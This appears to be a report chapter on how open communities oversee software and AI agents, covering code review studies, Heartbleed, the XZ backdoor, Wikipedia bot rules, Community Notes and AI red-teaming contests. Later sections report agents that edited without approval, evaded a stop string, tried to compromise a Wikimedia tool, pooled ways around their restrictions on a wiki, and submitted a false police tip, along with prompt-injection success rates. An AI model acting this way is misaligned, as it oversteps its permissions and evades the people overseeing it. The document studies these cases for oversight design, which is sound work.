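McIntosh mainly examined whether program components with more reviewed changes had fewer defects in the six months after release. In Qt 5.1, 11% of the fully reviewed components had such defects, against 35% of the rest. In Qt 5.0 the figures were 18% and 23%, a difference that could be due to chance. In ITK the fully reviewed components did worse, at 16% against 4%, though only 24 components had any defects. After McIntosh allowed for size, earlier defects and authorship, more reviewing was associated with fewer defects in Qt 5.0 and VTK, but had no significant association with defects in Qt 5.1 or ITK.

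Krutauz and colleagues repeated the analysis on the Qt data and then on Chrome. The apparent effect of review depended on which other variables they included, and models that left review out fitted the data as well or better. Earlier defects, size and authorship predicted later defects most reliably. In a discussion with them, McIntosh agreed that measures of review were unlikely to explain more than those traditional measures.

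This does not show that review is useless, because about 90% of Qt's components had complete coverage, which left little unreviewed code for comparison. Counts of defects after release also leave out the faults that reviewers caught. Thompson studied a very large sample of GitHub projects, where review coverage varied more, and estimated their security bugs with a neural network. Projects that merged fewer unreviewed changes tended to have fewer security bugs. Among projects that adopted review partway through their development, he found that it may have reduced security issues in those already prone to them, but the total number of reported issues could rise. That rise might be a benefit if people were reporting faults that they had previously let pass.

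### What reviewers miss, and for how long

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 code reviews in which reviewers caught a security flaw with 374 in which they missed one. All came from Chromium OS, the open-source operating system behind Google's laptops. The two numbers do not give a detection rate, because the researchers collected the two groups in different ways. Reviewers tended to catch flaws visible in a few lines of code, such as a miscalculated amount of memory. They tended to miss flaws that require running the program or understanding a larger part of it, such as how it manages users' identities. Changes spread over more directories were harder to check. Developers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss a flaw, perhaps because they were overloaded or received the harder cases.

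Many reviewers do not look for security flaws. When Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked about 180 developers what they focus on in review, nine mentioned security. When asked specifically about security, 111 said they always consider it. A reviewer who does look may still find nothing wrong with an individual change. Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues (2023) report in *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* that a vulnerability builds up over at least four contributing changes on average, so several people may each have approved a step that looked harmless.

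Deliberate searches also miss vulnerabilities. In an experiment Thompson describes, Edmundson and colleagues had reviewers inspect web software with known and planted vulnerabilities. No reviewer found them all, and more experienced reviewers did not do significantly better. Reviewers who found more real flaws also tended to raise more false alarms.

It is easier to measure how long missed flaws last. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) estimated how long 5,914 recorded vulnerabilities in 11 projects lasted, from the change that introduced each one to its fix. The average was about four years, but it varied by project, from about two years in Chromium to about seven in OpenSSL, a library for encrypting internet traffic, and nearly nine in the network tool Tcpdump.

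The lifetimes closely follow an exponential curve up to about 13 years, with half of the flaws gone after just under three years. Developers therefore fix about 22% of the surviving flaws each year, whether those flaws are one year old or ten, so years of public availability are weak evidence that a particular piece of code is clean. The data also include only flaws that somebody eventually found, so the true average lifetime must be longer.

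Ordinary bugs do not last as long as vulnerabilities. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, traced 125,183 Linux bugs, few of them recorded as vulnerabilities. They lasted 2.1 years on average, and half were fixed within about eight months. Alexopoulos and colleagues found an average of 4.7 years for Linux vulnerabilities. The two studies used different methods, but one would expect this gap if users run into ordinary bugs but not security flaws.

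Qu's figures also support a modest version of Linus's law, because bugs disappeared faster where people paid attention. Bugs lasted 1.4 years in graphics drivers, which have active maintainers and heavy automated testing, and 4.2 years in the drivers for a network that cars and industrial machines use. A developer introduced one memory leak into the networking code in August 2006 while fixing a different bug, and it remained until August 2025. Reproducing it required running a particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes.

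### Heartbleed: open code that few people examined

At the end of 2011 a contributor submitted a new feature to OpenSSL. A core developer reviewed and accepted it, but neither of them noticed that the code failed to check the length of a message. The project released the feature in March 2012. The missing check let an attacker make a server send back pieces of its memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys. A researcher at Google and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon found the flaw independently, and it became public in April 2014 under the name Heartbleed.

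The faulty code was public for more than two years. But OpenSSL, which hundreds of thousands of websites relied on, had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Jim Zemlin, then head of the Linux Foundation, said of such cases in 2015 that "the eyeballs weren't really looking". Each company that used OpenSSL could assume that somebody else had checked it, and had little reason to pay for a check that would benefit all the others.

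Heartbleed became the standard counterexample to Linus's law, but people found it early by OpenSSL's standards. The average OpenSSL vulnerability lasted more than three times as long, though the search that followed Heartbleed may have raised that average by uncovering older flaws.

### XZ Utils: a trusted maintainer turned hostile

XZ Utils is a small set of file-compression programs included in most versions of Linux. For years an unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. Starting in 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful patches. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to share control. He shared it with Jia Tan, who in February 2024 published a release with a hidden backdoor that would have let an attacker take over many computers through their remote login service.

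Code review did not catch the backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer with no role in the project, found it while measuring database performance on a test version of Linux. He noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should, investigated, and reported the backdoor on a public mailing list on 29 March 2024. Distributors quickly withdrew the release, before it had reached the stable versions of Linux that most servers run.

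The discovery partly fits Raymond's law, since a tester noticed a symptom and open code helped him trace it. But it depended on a slow backdoor and an unusually persistent tester, and a faster backdoor might have reached millions of machines. Public review offered little protection because the attacker, Jia Tan, could write, merge and release changes, and reviewers normally rely on a maintainer to use those powers well.

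The attack also casts doubt on trust based on a good record. The scientists and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 suggested supervising AI agents less closely once they prove reliable. Jia Tan had made useful contributions for more than two years and would have qualified for this lighter supervision.

### What AI systems found in code that people had reviewed for decades

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, in which it and about 50 partners used an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search important software for vulnerabilities. According to the software company ActiveState, within weeks the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that five million automated tests had missed.

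Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical. Security researchers, nearly all from six outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws and 62.4% as high or critical. If the rest are confirmed at the same rate, the scan found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

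These flaws had escaped their authors, the reviewers, the users and earlier tools. That is a poor result for public review, though it comes to fewer than four serious flaws per project. The reviewers' detection rate can't be calculated without knowing how many flaws they had already removed. It is also unknown how many flaws the model missed. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. Judging by the earlier search alone would have made Firefox seem much safer than it was.

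Adding an AI checker can therefore be far more useful than adding another person of the kind a project already has. AI can read code that no volunteer finds interesting enough to review, and it misses different things than earlier human reviewers and automated tests did. By contrast, Alexopoulos and colleagues found that fuzzers, tools that bombard a program with generated inputs, had not noticeably shortened the lifetimes of flaws in Linux. AI findings in software are also easy to judge, because the security firms could reproduce a flaw before reporting it.

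Flaws were found faster than they were fixed. Maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the company's public dashboard, which listed 1,596 disclosures in 281 projects and 97 known patches, counting flaws of every severity. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers, already facing many poor AI-written reports, asked Anthropic to slow down.

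In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious and objected that the company was withholding details while asking the public for trust. Anthropic reasonably replied to the first point that most of the flaws were still within the 90-day period and that maintainers fix some without announcing it. The outside firms' confirmations also make it unlikely that most of the flaws were imaginary. But other researchers cannot check the figures until Anthropic publishes the details, which it plans to do only after users have installed the patches.

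### Which conditions hold for AI agents

When an agent submits code to an open-source project, the precedent of open-source review applies in full. The patch waits for a reviewer, someone with write access decides whether to merge it, and a maintainer can later revert it. Most other actions by agents take effect without waiting for review. An agent that sends an email, makes a payment or deletes the only copy of a file has affected somebody before a community can review the action. Even in software, reverting a change may not undo the harm it caused. The repair to OpenSSL stopped further leaks, but it could not recover a key that an attacker had already copied.

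Code also stays the same for every reader, which is why a model in 2026 could find a mistake from the 1990s. An agent's conduct leaves a comparable record only if somebody keeps the logs and lets others read them. Running the agent again may not reproduce what it did. Old logs can still show a developer what to correct in the next version, but people outside the company usually cannot make the correction themselves, the way OpenSSL users could repair their own copies. Users of a company's closed agent can only complain or stop using it.

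Developers could restore something like the merge step by making agents pause for approval before irreversible actions. The person approving an action would have minutes to judge it, often knowing little about the steps that led to it. Reviewers of open-source code usually have longer, and the vulnerabilities they miss have still lasted four years on average.

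## Wikipedia and Community Notes: how open communities supervise bots and one another

Most Wikipedia edits appear at once, whereas open-source projects usually check a change before it takes effect. Anyone who objects to an edit can revert it, which means restoring the earlier version of the page. The site keeps every version and records which account made each change. Some readers will see vandalism before someone reverts it, but reverting it takes seconds.

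Wikipedia's volunteers treat bots more strictly than they treat human editors. A bot is a program that edits without a person deciding on each edit. The English edition's bot policy requires permission in advance because bots can edit far faster than people, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and a malfunction can cause severe disruption. Most bots repeat one narrow task and can't choose their own steps as an AI agent can, but volunteers have governed them for two decades, much longer than anyone has governed AI agents.

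### How a bot gets permission

The person who runs a bot, called its operator, gives it a separate account, usually with "Bot" at the end of the name, and must clearly identify their own account on the bot's page. The operator then files a public request describing exactly what the bot will do, how often and how fast, with links to discussions showing that other editors want the task done. Anyone may comment, and the Bot Approvals Group decides. This committee of volunteers, some of them bot developers, has existed in some form since 2004, according to *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017).

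The group normally allows a short trial first. The bot has to run slowly enough for people to review its edits, and the operator fixes its mistakes. If the trial goes well, the group approves that one task, and a completely new task usually needs a new request.

Approved bots still have limits. By custom, they make no more than 20 edits a minute without explicit approval. They may not correct spelling unsupervised, because nobody can foresee every case where an apparent mistake is right. Bots that revert vandalism are an exception, provided the community that will have to live with their false alarms has accepted the rate beforehand.

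Approval also makes a bot less visible, because the site's list of recent changes, which many volunteers watch, hides approved bots' edits by default. This keeps the list readable, but fewer people see a bot's mistakes, so oversight relies more on how complaints are handled. The operator must answer complaints and repair damage. Many bots have a stop button on their page that other editors can use. Any administrator, a trusted editor with extra technical powers, can block a bot that lacks approval, goes beyond it or malfunctions. The English edition has about 800 administrators, so an editor with a concern doesn't need to reach one particular person. Editors can also ask for a review of an approval, and the group can withdraw it.

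### What happened when an anti-vandalism bot stopped

People and bots catch vandalism together. Bots scan new edits and revert those that look like vandalism, faster than any person could. Volunteers follow live lists of changes or watch pages they care about, and readers sometimes fix the vandalism that remains.

ClueBot NG, one of the busiest of these bots, stopped working four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks each time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used the outages as a natural experiment, since each outage removed one checker while the rest of the system kept running. During the outages, the time to revert edits almost doubled and a smaller share of edits was reverted, but volunteers and other tools eventually reverted the ones that had been missed.

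ClueBot NG therefore seems to have sped up the removal of bad edits more than it increased the number caught. That speed matters a lot on a site with many readers. But the study could only count bad edits that somebody eventually reverted, so a plausible falsehood that nobody noticed would be missing from the data whether or not the bot was running. The outages also lasted only a few weeks, so we can't tell from them whether volunteers could have kept up the extra work for years.

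Some of the bots' false alarms affect newcomers. Geiger and Halfaker (2017) mention earlier research on new editors whose first contributions were reverted by an anti-vandalism bot. Editors treated this way may not return, and the community then loses people who might have helped check others' work.

### Whether the bots fight one another

When many operators run their own bots, the bots might repeatedly undo one another's work. In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) looked for this in all edits to 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. On the English edition, the average bot had reverted other bots 105 times, while the average for humans was 3. Some pairs of bots reverted each other for years, with reverts typically about a month apart. Tsvetkova and colleagues attribute this to volunteers creating bots individually, with no formal mechanism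 for coordinating with other bots' owners.

Tsvetkova and colleagues' own data make the conflict look milder. Bots edited much more than people did, but a smaller proportion of the bots' edits were reverts. Most of the disagreement involved bots that maintained links between articles on the same subject in different languages. In 2013 many language editions began to take these links from Wikidata, a shared database, and the researchers believed this had ended the conflict.

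Geiger and Halfaker objected to the measure itself, because a revert need not be a conflict. Their main example is Addbot, which removed language links that Wikidata had made redundant. In March 2013 it reverted 146,614 contributions by other bots in about 20 days, which a simple count would treat as the largest bot fight ever recorded. Its operator, Adam Shoreland, had applied for permission in February, the bot's 32nd such application, and the Bot Approvals Group had discussed and approved the task within two days. He had also asked the other language editions for approval and set up a public page to track their responses. Nobody raised a major objection.

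To see how typical this was, Geiger and Halfaker read cases in context and then sorted reverts by the summaries that bots leave with their edits. They concluded that the supposed conflicts were overwhelmingly routine work, and often collaboration. Halfaker had a stake in the findings because he worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit organisation that hosts Wikipedia, but he and Geiger published their data and code for others to check.

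The Addbot case makes it hard to treat every revert as a fight. Researchers who count how often AI agents undo or block one another will also have trouble telling which of these actions are conflicts. They may have only a log of each agent's actions, without the kind of approval requests and edit summaries that Geiger and Halfaker could use to see what each Wikipedia bot was supposed to be doing.

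### AI-written text

Language models posed a different problem for the community because they produce text that looks like the work of a competent editor. In 2023, volunteers set up a group to find and clean up such text, and the group maintains a guide to the signs of AI writing. In August 2025, the English edition allowed editors to nominate suspected AI-generated articles for speedy deletion, which skips the usual discussion. In March 2026, it banned AI-generated content from new and existing articles, after a discussion among more than 40 editors overwhelmingly supported the ban (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Editors may still use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and to translate articles from other editions, if they review the result.

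Part of the reason is that editors have lost a quick way to judge contributors. Sage Ross, a longtime editor, explained in Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) that editors used to decide how far to trust a contributor by whether the writing was coherent and showed familiarity with the subject. AI text passes that test whether or not it is accurate. Checking whether the cited source supports the sentence is slower, but Ross thinks AI text usually fails this test. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, said he had found at least one such failure in every piece of his students' writing that a detection program flagged. He was describing only flagged work, and text by human beginners may also fail this test fairly often.

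The program, made by Pangram Labs, seems to raise few false alarms. When Wiki Education ran it on years of old student work, it flagged nothing written before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The test didn't measure how much AI text the program misses. Teachers use a flag as a reason to talk to the student, and sometimes the AI text was already in the Wikipedia article the student was editing.

The community was willing to skip discussion because AI agents can write articles much faster than volunteers can check them. If an agent could write an article in two minutes and a volunteer needed 20 minutes to check its citations, an agent running all day would produce 720 articles, which would take 240 hours to check. Open editing had worked because undoing a bad edit took less effort than making one. Speedy deletion restores that advantage by letting editors remove an article for obvious signs of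 AI origin, without testing each claim. However, they will sometimes delete an accurate article.

### Agents that edited without approval

In early March 2026 an account named TomWikiAssist began editing articles about AI safety and forecasting and created several new ones. Volunteers who review every new article recognised the style and flagged it on 6 March. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the account replied that it was an AI agent built on Anthropic's model Claude and added a statement to its user page taking responsibility for its sources. One editor posted a string of characters meant to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped. Another editor blocked the account.

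Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own discussion page. Some days later, the editor who had blocked the agent asked about its purpose, and it answered at length and named its alleged operator. The string of characters did not stop it this time, apparently because the operator had changed the agent's code. It posted a complaint about an editor's conduct and asked uninvolved editors to file it formally on its behalf. It then lost access to the discussion page too and moved to a personal blog, where, Gizmodo reports, it conceded that it had not applied for approval and called the block "Fair."

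The community caught this agent within days or weeks and suffered little damage, but the case makes its defences look stronger than they are, because the agent wrote in a recognisable style and admitted what it was. The bot rules mainly target fast, high-volume editing, and an agent can edit at a human pace. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and connected through home internet addresses that hid its origin. They blocked it too. Neither case shows how many agents edit unnoticed.

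A larger case came to light in October. After reports that OpenAI's agents had misused other websites, the Wikimedia Foundation searched its own records and found activity it attributed to them. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the agents had tried to compromise a public note-taking tool and changed a citation tool's settings, apparently to fetch data from other sites through it. Their millions of automated requests may also have contributed to a partial outage in May. The Foundation found no sign that the agents had compromised its systems or data.

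Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) adds that almost all the edits were tests in sandboxes, pages set aside for practice, and that nobody had sought approval for them. English Wikipedia permits a very small number of sandbox tests without approval, so a volunteer who saw one of these edits might reasonably have ignored it. The pattern became clear only when staff examined many records together. Several months passed between the outage and the announcement, and the Foundation complained about the effort needed to identify who was responsible. In Muncaster's *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (2026), the Foundation's technology chief, Selena Deckelmann, asks AI companies at least to make their agents easy for site owners to identify.

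A wiki with few active members fared much worse. DseWiki, a site for German software developers, is about 25 years old and had gone largely quiet, according to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Hijacked German Wiki to Cheat, OpenAI Delayed Disclosure*. OpenAI's agents first wrote to it on 24 May 2026. They used it as a message board to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions, making more than 15,000 edits in total, according to tbreak. A moderator began deleting their pages in June. Messages quoted in a report carried by Euronext show that the agents made backup pages and told one another where to look. Like Wikipedia, DseWiki had open editing and the power to delete pages, but too few people were watching it, and one moderator could not delete pages as fast as the agents made them.

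Blocking also affected these agents less than it affects an ordinary bot operator. Shoreland had a reputation and a record of 32 applications to lose if he misused Addbot. TomWikiAssist lost an account and continued elsewhere. Sanctioning an account deters misconduct only if a person who values the account controls the agent, which is why the policy requires a named operator.

### Community Notes: agreement between people who usually disagree

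Wikipedia's editors settle most disputes by discussion, which takes time and some willingness to compromise. Community Notes, a system on the social network X, uses ratings instead of discussion. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, other users rate the notes, and an algorithm decides which ones everybody sees. The system started in 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still called Twitter.

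If a simple majority decided, the larger political camp could attach notes to its opponents' posts at will. The algorithm instead looks for notes that people who usually disagree with each other both rate as helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) set out the method in *Birdwatch*. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The model predicts each rating as follows:

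predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

- μ is the overall mean, a baseline for all ratings of all notes.
- i_u is the rater term. It is high for a person who tends to rate every note as helpful.
- i_n is the note term. It measures how helpful people find the note after the model has allowed for their viewpoints.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. If both have the same sign, their product is positive and raises the prediction. If the signs differ, it lowers it.

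The program receives no information about anyone's politics. It adjusts all these numbers until its predictions match the real ratings as closely as possible. If two groups repeatedly disagree about the same notes, their viewpoint factors end up with opposite signs. The program also penalises large rater and note terms more heavily than large viewpoint factors, so it attributes a note's popularity to shared viewpoint when that can explain it. In the basic version, a note can be shown only if its note term is at least 0.40, though X has since added further models and checks.

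Suppose the overall mean is 0.3, every rater term is 0, and every rater has a viewpoint factor of either +1 or −1. This example ignores the penalty to keep the arithmetic simple. A hundred people rate each of two notes.

| | Note A | Note B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raters with viewpoint +1 | 90, of whom 90 say helpful | 50, of whom 45 say helpful |
| Raters with viewpoint −1 | 10, of whom none say helpful | 50, of whom 35 say helpful |
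| Share of all raters who say helpful | 90% | 80% |
| Viewpoint factor of the note | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Note term | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Shown? | No | Yes |

For Note A, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for raters on the first side and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for raters on the other side, which matches their actual ratings. Note A is more popular overall, but it fails because all of its support comes from one side. Note B passes because most people on both sides found it helpful.

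This is a practical answer to correlated errors, because the algorithm does not treat ninety people who share a viewpoint as ninety separate pieces of evidence. But it can only account for differences in viewpoint that show up in past ratings. If both camps believe the same falsehood, they will approve a note that repeats it. A group that rated against its real views for long enough could also pass for the other side, which is one form of the wider problem of fake participants.

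### How well the notes work

Community Notes shown to the public are mostly accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccination, the subject researchers have checked most carefully. *Characteristics of X (Formerly Twitter) Community Notes Addressing COVID-19 Vaccination Misinformation* (Allen, Desai and colleagues, 2024) examined 205 notes and found 97.5% of them entirely accurate. Notes about vaccines can cite a large body of medical evidence, so notes on a politician's disputed remark may be less accurate.

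Notes also slow the spread of a post once they appear. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed about 40,000 posts for which users had proposed notes, and compared those that received a visible note with similar posts that did not. After a note appeared, a post got 46% fewer reposts and 44% fewer likes than it otherwise would have, but over the post's whole life the reduction in reposts was 12%. Since 12 is about a quarter of 46, roughly three-quarters of the spreading had probably happened before the note appeared. This delay probably explains why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) found no clear fall in engagement with misleading posts across the platform.

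The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, reported in 2025 that more than 90% of some 1.76 million notes had not reached the public. Many of these presumably deserved to fail, because they were duplicates, opinions or mistakes. But *Rated Not Helpful*, a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the US election for which users had proposed accurate notes. It reports that X had not shown those notes to all users on 209 of the posts, or 74%. The group chose the posts and judged the notes itself, so the figure is not a rate for the whole platform. Still, we would expect many accurate notes to fail on a divisive subject, because the strict threshold that keeps out partisan notes also keeps out accurate ones that one side dislikes.

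### AI systems as note writers

In July 2025 X began a trial in which AI systems could write notes. X labels these notes as AI-written. People rate them, and they have to pass the same test as any other note. An AI writer must also produce notes that score well before it can publish any.

An earlier experiment suggested that this could help when notes fail to win agreement. In *Supernotes*, De, Bakker and colleagues (2024) had a language model combine the existing notes on a post into new ones, then chose the version that a simulated panel of diverse raters was most likely to approve. Human participants preferred the result to the best existing note about three-quarters of the time. They judged helpfulness, and a note can seem helpful to both sides because it is well written or because it leaves out an awkward fact.

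*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), some of whose authors work for X, argues that people should do the rating but acknowledges this danger. A model that learns from ratings may learn to write notes that are persuasive rather than accurate. Human writers may also lose interest if machines write most of the notes. AI writers can produce far more notes than people have time to rate, which could delay the ratings a good note needs while the post is still spreading.

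## Outsiders who test AI agents and report faults

A Wikipedia volunteer can read every change an agent makes on the site. Elsewhere, the company that built the agent usually keeps the record of its actions, and everyone else sees only what the agent does in front of them. Some people still find faults by testing agents for prize money or research, and others complain after an agent's mistake affects them.

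| Route | What the outsider sees | What she reports, and to whom | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public competition | The agent's behaviour in a simulated workplace | Each successful attack, to the organiser | Judges confirm it, and the organiser may reuse it to test later models |
| Bug bounty | The public product | A flaw of a kind the company has agreed to consider, to the company | The company decides whether to accept it, pay for it and fix it |
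| Independent research | The public product, or the model itself if the company releases it | Any fault she can demonstrate, to the developers or in print | Other researchers can repeat the test, and developers may respond |
| Incident database | News stories and other people's accounts | An event that caused or could have caused harm, to the database's editors | The editors publish an entry but cannot order a correction |
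| Complaint | The damage, and often not its cause | The damage, to the company, a regulator or a court | Somebody may investigate, if they can trace the agent |

### A public competition with 22 models

Public contests to break AI systems are older than today's agents. In August 2023, more than 2,000 visitors to DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, tried to make chatbots misbehave. A chatbot that fails such a test produces bad text, while an agent might take a harmful action, such as sending one patient's medical records to another patient.

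That was one of 44 scenarios in the largest public contest in attacking AI agents up to that time, held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, which the security company Gray Swan ran on its website. Its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The agents ran on 22 models, some not yet released, from eight companies. Each scenario gave an agent a job, simulated tools and rules to follow. Participants knew which rule they had to make the agent break, but not which company's model they were attacking. An AI judge ruled on each attempt, and experts at AISI heard appeals. The organisers offered $171,800 in prizes.

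Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to commit violations chosen by the organisers. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 29. The success rate per session was higher, at 12.7%, because one session could include many attempts. It was 5.7% when participants gave the agent hostile instructions directly and 27.1% when they hid the instructions in material the agent read during its work. Participants repeatedly got every model to commit every type of violation.

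The contest shows that inviting a crowd to look for faults can uncover a great many in a month, including in models whose developers had already tested them. Its figures do not measure how often an ordinary user meets a fault, because the participants were trying to cause one and could keep trying. The contest also could not reveal misconduct that nobody thought to provoke.

Faults found on one model often carried over to others. Zou and colleagues tried successful attacks on other models and found that attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on the weaker ones too. Models from the same company also tended to share weaknesses. The researchers then ran 4,700 selected attacks on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. On the first attempt, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. Within ten attempts, most models had broken them in nearly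 all scenarios. High rates were to be expected because the researchers had picked attacks known to work, but a real attacker could do the same.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. All of these models are well over a year old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. The carry-over of attacks between models matters more for community oversight, because it is another form of correlated error. If an AI checker reads the same web page as the agent it is watching, hostile text on that page could mislead both, even if they come from different companies. A fault that a tester finds in one company's agent may well exist in several others, whose developers also need to know.

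### Where a report goes

The most established way for outsiders to report faults to a developer is the bug bounty, in which a company pays them for reporting flaws in its products. Companies took the practice from software security, where a flaw is usually a mistake in one company's code, and it suits faults in AI agents less well. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting such faults in *FLARE-AI*, including those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, several incident databases, and coordinators such as CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of software flaws. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including the developers who would receive the reports.

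Many of the AI researchers interviewed did not know that the developers' reporting channels existed. Those who know about the channels have to work out which one accepts the kind of fault they found. Google, for example, distinguishes four kinds of prompt-based attack, accepts three of them in its bounty programme, and sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports.

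The forms have between 7 and 53 fields. People are more likely to finish a short form, but it may not give the developer enough information to reproduce the fault. Developers want to know the model's version, the product in which the person used it, and the person's location, since laws differ from place to place, but most forms collect only the model's name. Some evidence may be illegal even to possess or submit, such as sexual images of children produced by a model, and few of the reporting systems include instructions for such cases.

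When a fault affects several developers, the reporter has to find and complete a separate form for each one, because the company that receives a report does not normally pass it on. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. In one agreement, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, committed to exchanging information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities (Future of Life Institute, 2025). It is unclear how the members use this agreement. It covers only risks to national security and public safety, so it would probably not apply to an agent that submits forms it should have left alone.

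Longpre and colleagues, building on a paper some of them published in 2025, propose a single form for reporting any kind of flaw. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form stops the ordinary process and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are required, and reporters can fill in up to 30. The program then produces a machine-readable report and suggests developers, databases and public agencies to send it to. The reporter can choose among them or keep the file private, and the system stores no copy.

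*FLARE-AI* lets the sender choose who receives a report, whereas *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends centres that would forward reports to anyone who subscribes to their subject. For example, Meta could subscribe to reports tagged with its model Llama 3.3, and a government agency could subscribe to reports about cybersecurity. This would help when the person who found a fault doesn't know who else it affects.

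Either arrangement would improve reporting, but a developer could still ignore the reports. Longpre and colleagues tried early versions of the form with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws. They have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. A single form that reaches dozens of organisations also lets a careless reporter take up the time of all of them.

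#### Protection for people who test in good faith

A researcher who tests whether an agent breaks its rules has to try to make it break them, which the company's terms of use may forbid. She could lose her account or be sued, even though her work helps the company. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers who act in good faith and keep to agreed limits. Longpre and colleagues call this protection essential, and admit that a better reporting form does not settle who is liable when a test goes wrong. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* proposes pairing the promise with written rules of engagement, so that both sides know beforehand what a tester may do.

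It is harder to protect researchers from lawsuits when they test agents than when they test chatbots. A company can promise not to sue a researcher over its own product, but it can't promise that the owner of a website the agent damages during the test won't sue. This is a good reason to test in simulated workplaces, as the 2025 contest did, although these tests show only how agents behave in simulations.

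### What incident databases record and miss

Some faults appear only once agents are in use. Incident databases collect these cases from many companies so that researchers can look for patterns. The best known include the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents, since they may reveal the same faults as accidents.

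Incident databases rely heavily on news coverage, so they mostly capture events that somebody noticed, traced to an AI system and made public. They are likely to omit near misses, faults that companies discover privately, and harm to people who never learn that an AI was involved. Developers could fill some of these gaps, but CalMatters (2025) reports that a Stanford University group studied 13 AI companies and found only three that regularly report incidents.

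The capture-recapture method used to count fish would underestimate how many incidents two databases miss if both draw on the same news stories, because shared sources increase their overlap. A rise in entries is also hard to interpret, since agents might be causing more trouble or reporters might only have become more interested in it.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information about one case and recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter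 personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police on 7 October and published an account on 9 October. The police had not known about the tip. They searched their records and found that it had gone to spam and that no homicide investigator had received it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable." Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that Anthropic also briefed the White House on this and other cases involving government agencies.

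The police had the tip for 81 days, but nobody there had a reason to look at it because it was in the spam filter, which protected the investigation but also hid the fault. Even a detective who read the message would have seen a vague tip like those people send. Anthropic's records could show that an AI had written it, but the police did not have them. More outside checkers would therefore have made little difference. A label identifying the sender as Anthropic's agent might have helped, because the police could then have complained the next morning. The Wikimedia Foundation asked AI companies for much the same thing after its own trouble with agents.

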